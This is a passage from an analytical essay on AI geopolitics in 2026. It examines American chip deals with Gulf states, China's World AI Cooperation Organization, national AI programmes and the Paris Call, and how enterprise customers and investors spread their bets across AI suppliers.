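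Qatar followed a year later. Under the deal described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), Qatar may receive up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, with 200,000 going to data centres that American companies operate and 100,000 to Qatar's national AI company. The security conditions, which the department compares to those in its earlier deals in the region, cover physical access, remote access and checks on customers. American officials will monitor compliance, including for the Qatari company's chips. The deal builds on a May 2025 economic partnership that the department values at $1.2 trillion or more and that includes Qatari investment in the United States.

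The best evidence of what the Gulf states had to give up comes from before these deals, when G42 dropped its business in China to get American technology. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that the company could not work with both the United States and China and was phasing out Chinese hardware. It sold its stakes in Chinese companies soon afterwards, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it.

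Whether this counts as gain or pressure depends on the baseline. The Gulf states gained a great deal compared with early 2025, when licences were scarce, but compared with early 2023 they paid for access that the United States had taken away. Gain still seems the better description, because the new quantities far exceed anything these states were buying before the licences, and the UAE has been more eager than a reluctant follower would be. According to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026), the UAE joined Pax Silica early to shape the rules and proposed a system for tracking the location and use of American chips. A government with plenty of money and energy may well accept close monitoring if that persuades the United States to sell it more chips.

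The UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia all host American forces, and Iran fired missiles at the American base in Qatar in June 2025. Their AI deals can't be separated cleanly from American protection.

Gulf states that use American chips also use Chinese AI models. In September 2025 a university in Abu Dhabi and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen, which they ran on American chips. The same year, the Saudi oil company Aramco made a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek available in its data centre in Dammam. The United States controls who may buy its chips, but it is much harder to control what people run on them. Saudi Arabia has obtained American chips without joining Pax Silica, so countries evidently negotiate access to chips separately from membership.

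### China's organisation

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries, including China, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among the signatories.

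Founding members receive a seat in a body that may write rules and standards, and they can hope for Chinese help. President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. If the other 28 founders shared all of them equally, each would get about 36 a year. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, reports that the founding agreement commits the organisation to AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. The article mentions no duty to buy Chinese systems or to stay out of American groups.

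Signatories had so little to gain or lose that signing is at most weak evidence of alignment with China. Many poorer countries have few other ways to influence how AI develops. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the launch and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Russia's signature is even weaker evidence of the organisation's appeal, because American export controls had already cut Russia off from advanced chips.

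Kazakhstan belongs to both the American and Chinese groups, and is the clearest case of hedging among their members. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) lists it as a member of the American group in June, three weeks before it signed China's agreement. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership at the launch. Kazakhstan borders both Russia and China, exports minerals that both sides want, and has not had to choose between them.

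Indonesia and Brazil, also founders of the Chinese organisation, are among the five listed countries that now need licences for American chips. The stated reason for listing all five is diversion, and Singapore's inclusion also suggests that the requirement is not a punishment for founding the organisation. Punishment would be a more reasonable suspicion if the United States later lifted the requirement for Singapore but kept it for Indonesia and Brazil without any difference in smuggling.

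### National programmes and the Paris Call

Many governments are paying for their own AI. In August 2025 South Korea chose five teams to build domestic models, and in October Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to the South Korean government and large companies in the country. The European Union announced a €20 billion fund in February 2025 for a few very large AI data centres. South Korea and the EU have also joined Pax Silica.

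These programmes look like hedges. A country that owns data centres and can train its own models has an alternative if a foreign company raises its prices or withdraws access. But most of the chips are American, so a long embargo would stop such a programme from growing. We could call it balancing if the government also paid for a supply of chips that the United States could not interrupt, or agreed with other countries to respond together to an embargo.

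China is doing the first of these. It has spent heavily on its own chip industry for years, and in September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese regulators had told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. The order is good evidence because it denies Chinese companies a product they want. It may also help explain why American records show many approvals for China but no confirmed deliveries, though delays or American conditions on the sales could also be reasons.

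Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. The United States and China did not sign, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did, so the call is not an attempt by countries that lead neither bloc to resist the leading American developers. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), and it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. It does not pool chips or money, or oblige anyone to refuse anything.

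So it isn't balancing, and it is barely a hedge, because it gives the signatories no separate source of AI. The governments may just want safer AI. Evidence of joint resistance would be a commitment that demands more of them, such as a shared data centre or a promise by the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to withhold equipment together if the United States cut any one of them off.

### Customers and investors

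Companies that buy AI have mostly spread their spending over a few suppliers. Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor with an interest in the result, estimated in December 2025 how businesses divided their spending on language models.

| Supplier | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |
| All three | 69% | 88% |

Spending became more concentrated, but among three companies rather than one, and OpenAI, the early leader, lost nearly half of its share. If the market had tipped, we would expect OpenAI's 2023 lead to have grown.

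Using several suppliers at once is probably a large part of the reason. When the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 corporate technology chiefs in 2025, 37% were using five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. Some of those models may have come from the same company, so the survey may somewhat overstate how many suppliers they use. Software sellers also use several suppliers. According to Stan, the package Salesforce offers through the export programme runs on both its own models and other companies'. The programme's rules also let a company join several competing groups.

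Anthropic's growth in 2026 looks more like a bandwagon, but revenue alone can't show whether customers left other suppliers. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), which draws on a securities filing of 2 November, reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, about twelve times what it had been a year earlier. The same customers may also be spending more with OpenAI, since spending on AI has been rising everywhere. Evidence of a bandwagon would have to show customers cancelling other contracts and choosing Anthropic because others had, rather than because its models suited their work.

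The same filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The suppliers now have a strong interest in Anthropic's success, because they will lose a great deal if it can't pay. But Anthropic made these commitments, so they are better evidence of how much growth it expects than of its suppliers' loyalty.

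The largest suppliers and investors have backed several competitors. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI when it agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Nvidia promised Anthropic up to $10 billion in the same deal, two months after announcing plans to put up to $100 billion into OpenAI. Amazon, an early investor in Anthropic, signed a $38 billion contract in November to supply OpenAI with computing power. Google sells chips to Anthropic, owns part of the company, and competes with it.

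By the test used for states, these investors hedged for gain. They can hold shares in two rivals at once and profit if either does well, an option Bulgaria and Italy did not have in 1915. That may change if governments pick favourites. Stan mentions reports that the US government is about to name Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as national champions, which could draw customers and capital toward them.

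Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give customers another way to avoid depending on a leader. The best of them in late 2026 are Chinese and some months behind the strongest American models. Researchers at MIT and the company Hugging Face found that Chinese open models overtook American ones in downloads over the year to August 2025, with about 17% of the total against 16%. But Menlo estimates that open models of all kinds made up only 11% of companies' use of language models in 2025, and Chinese ones about 1%.

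Downloads are even weaker evidence of alignment than purchases, because the user doesn't pay or sign anything. But downloads give a leader less leverage over its followers, because it can't withdraw a model they have already downloaded.
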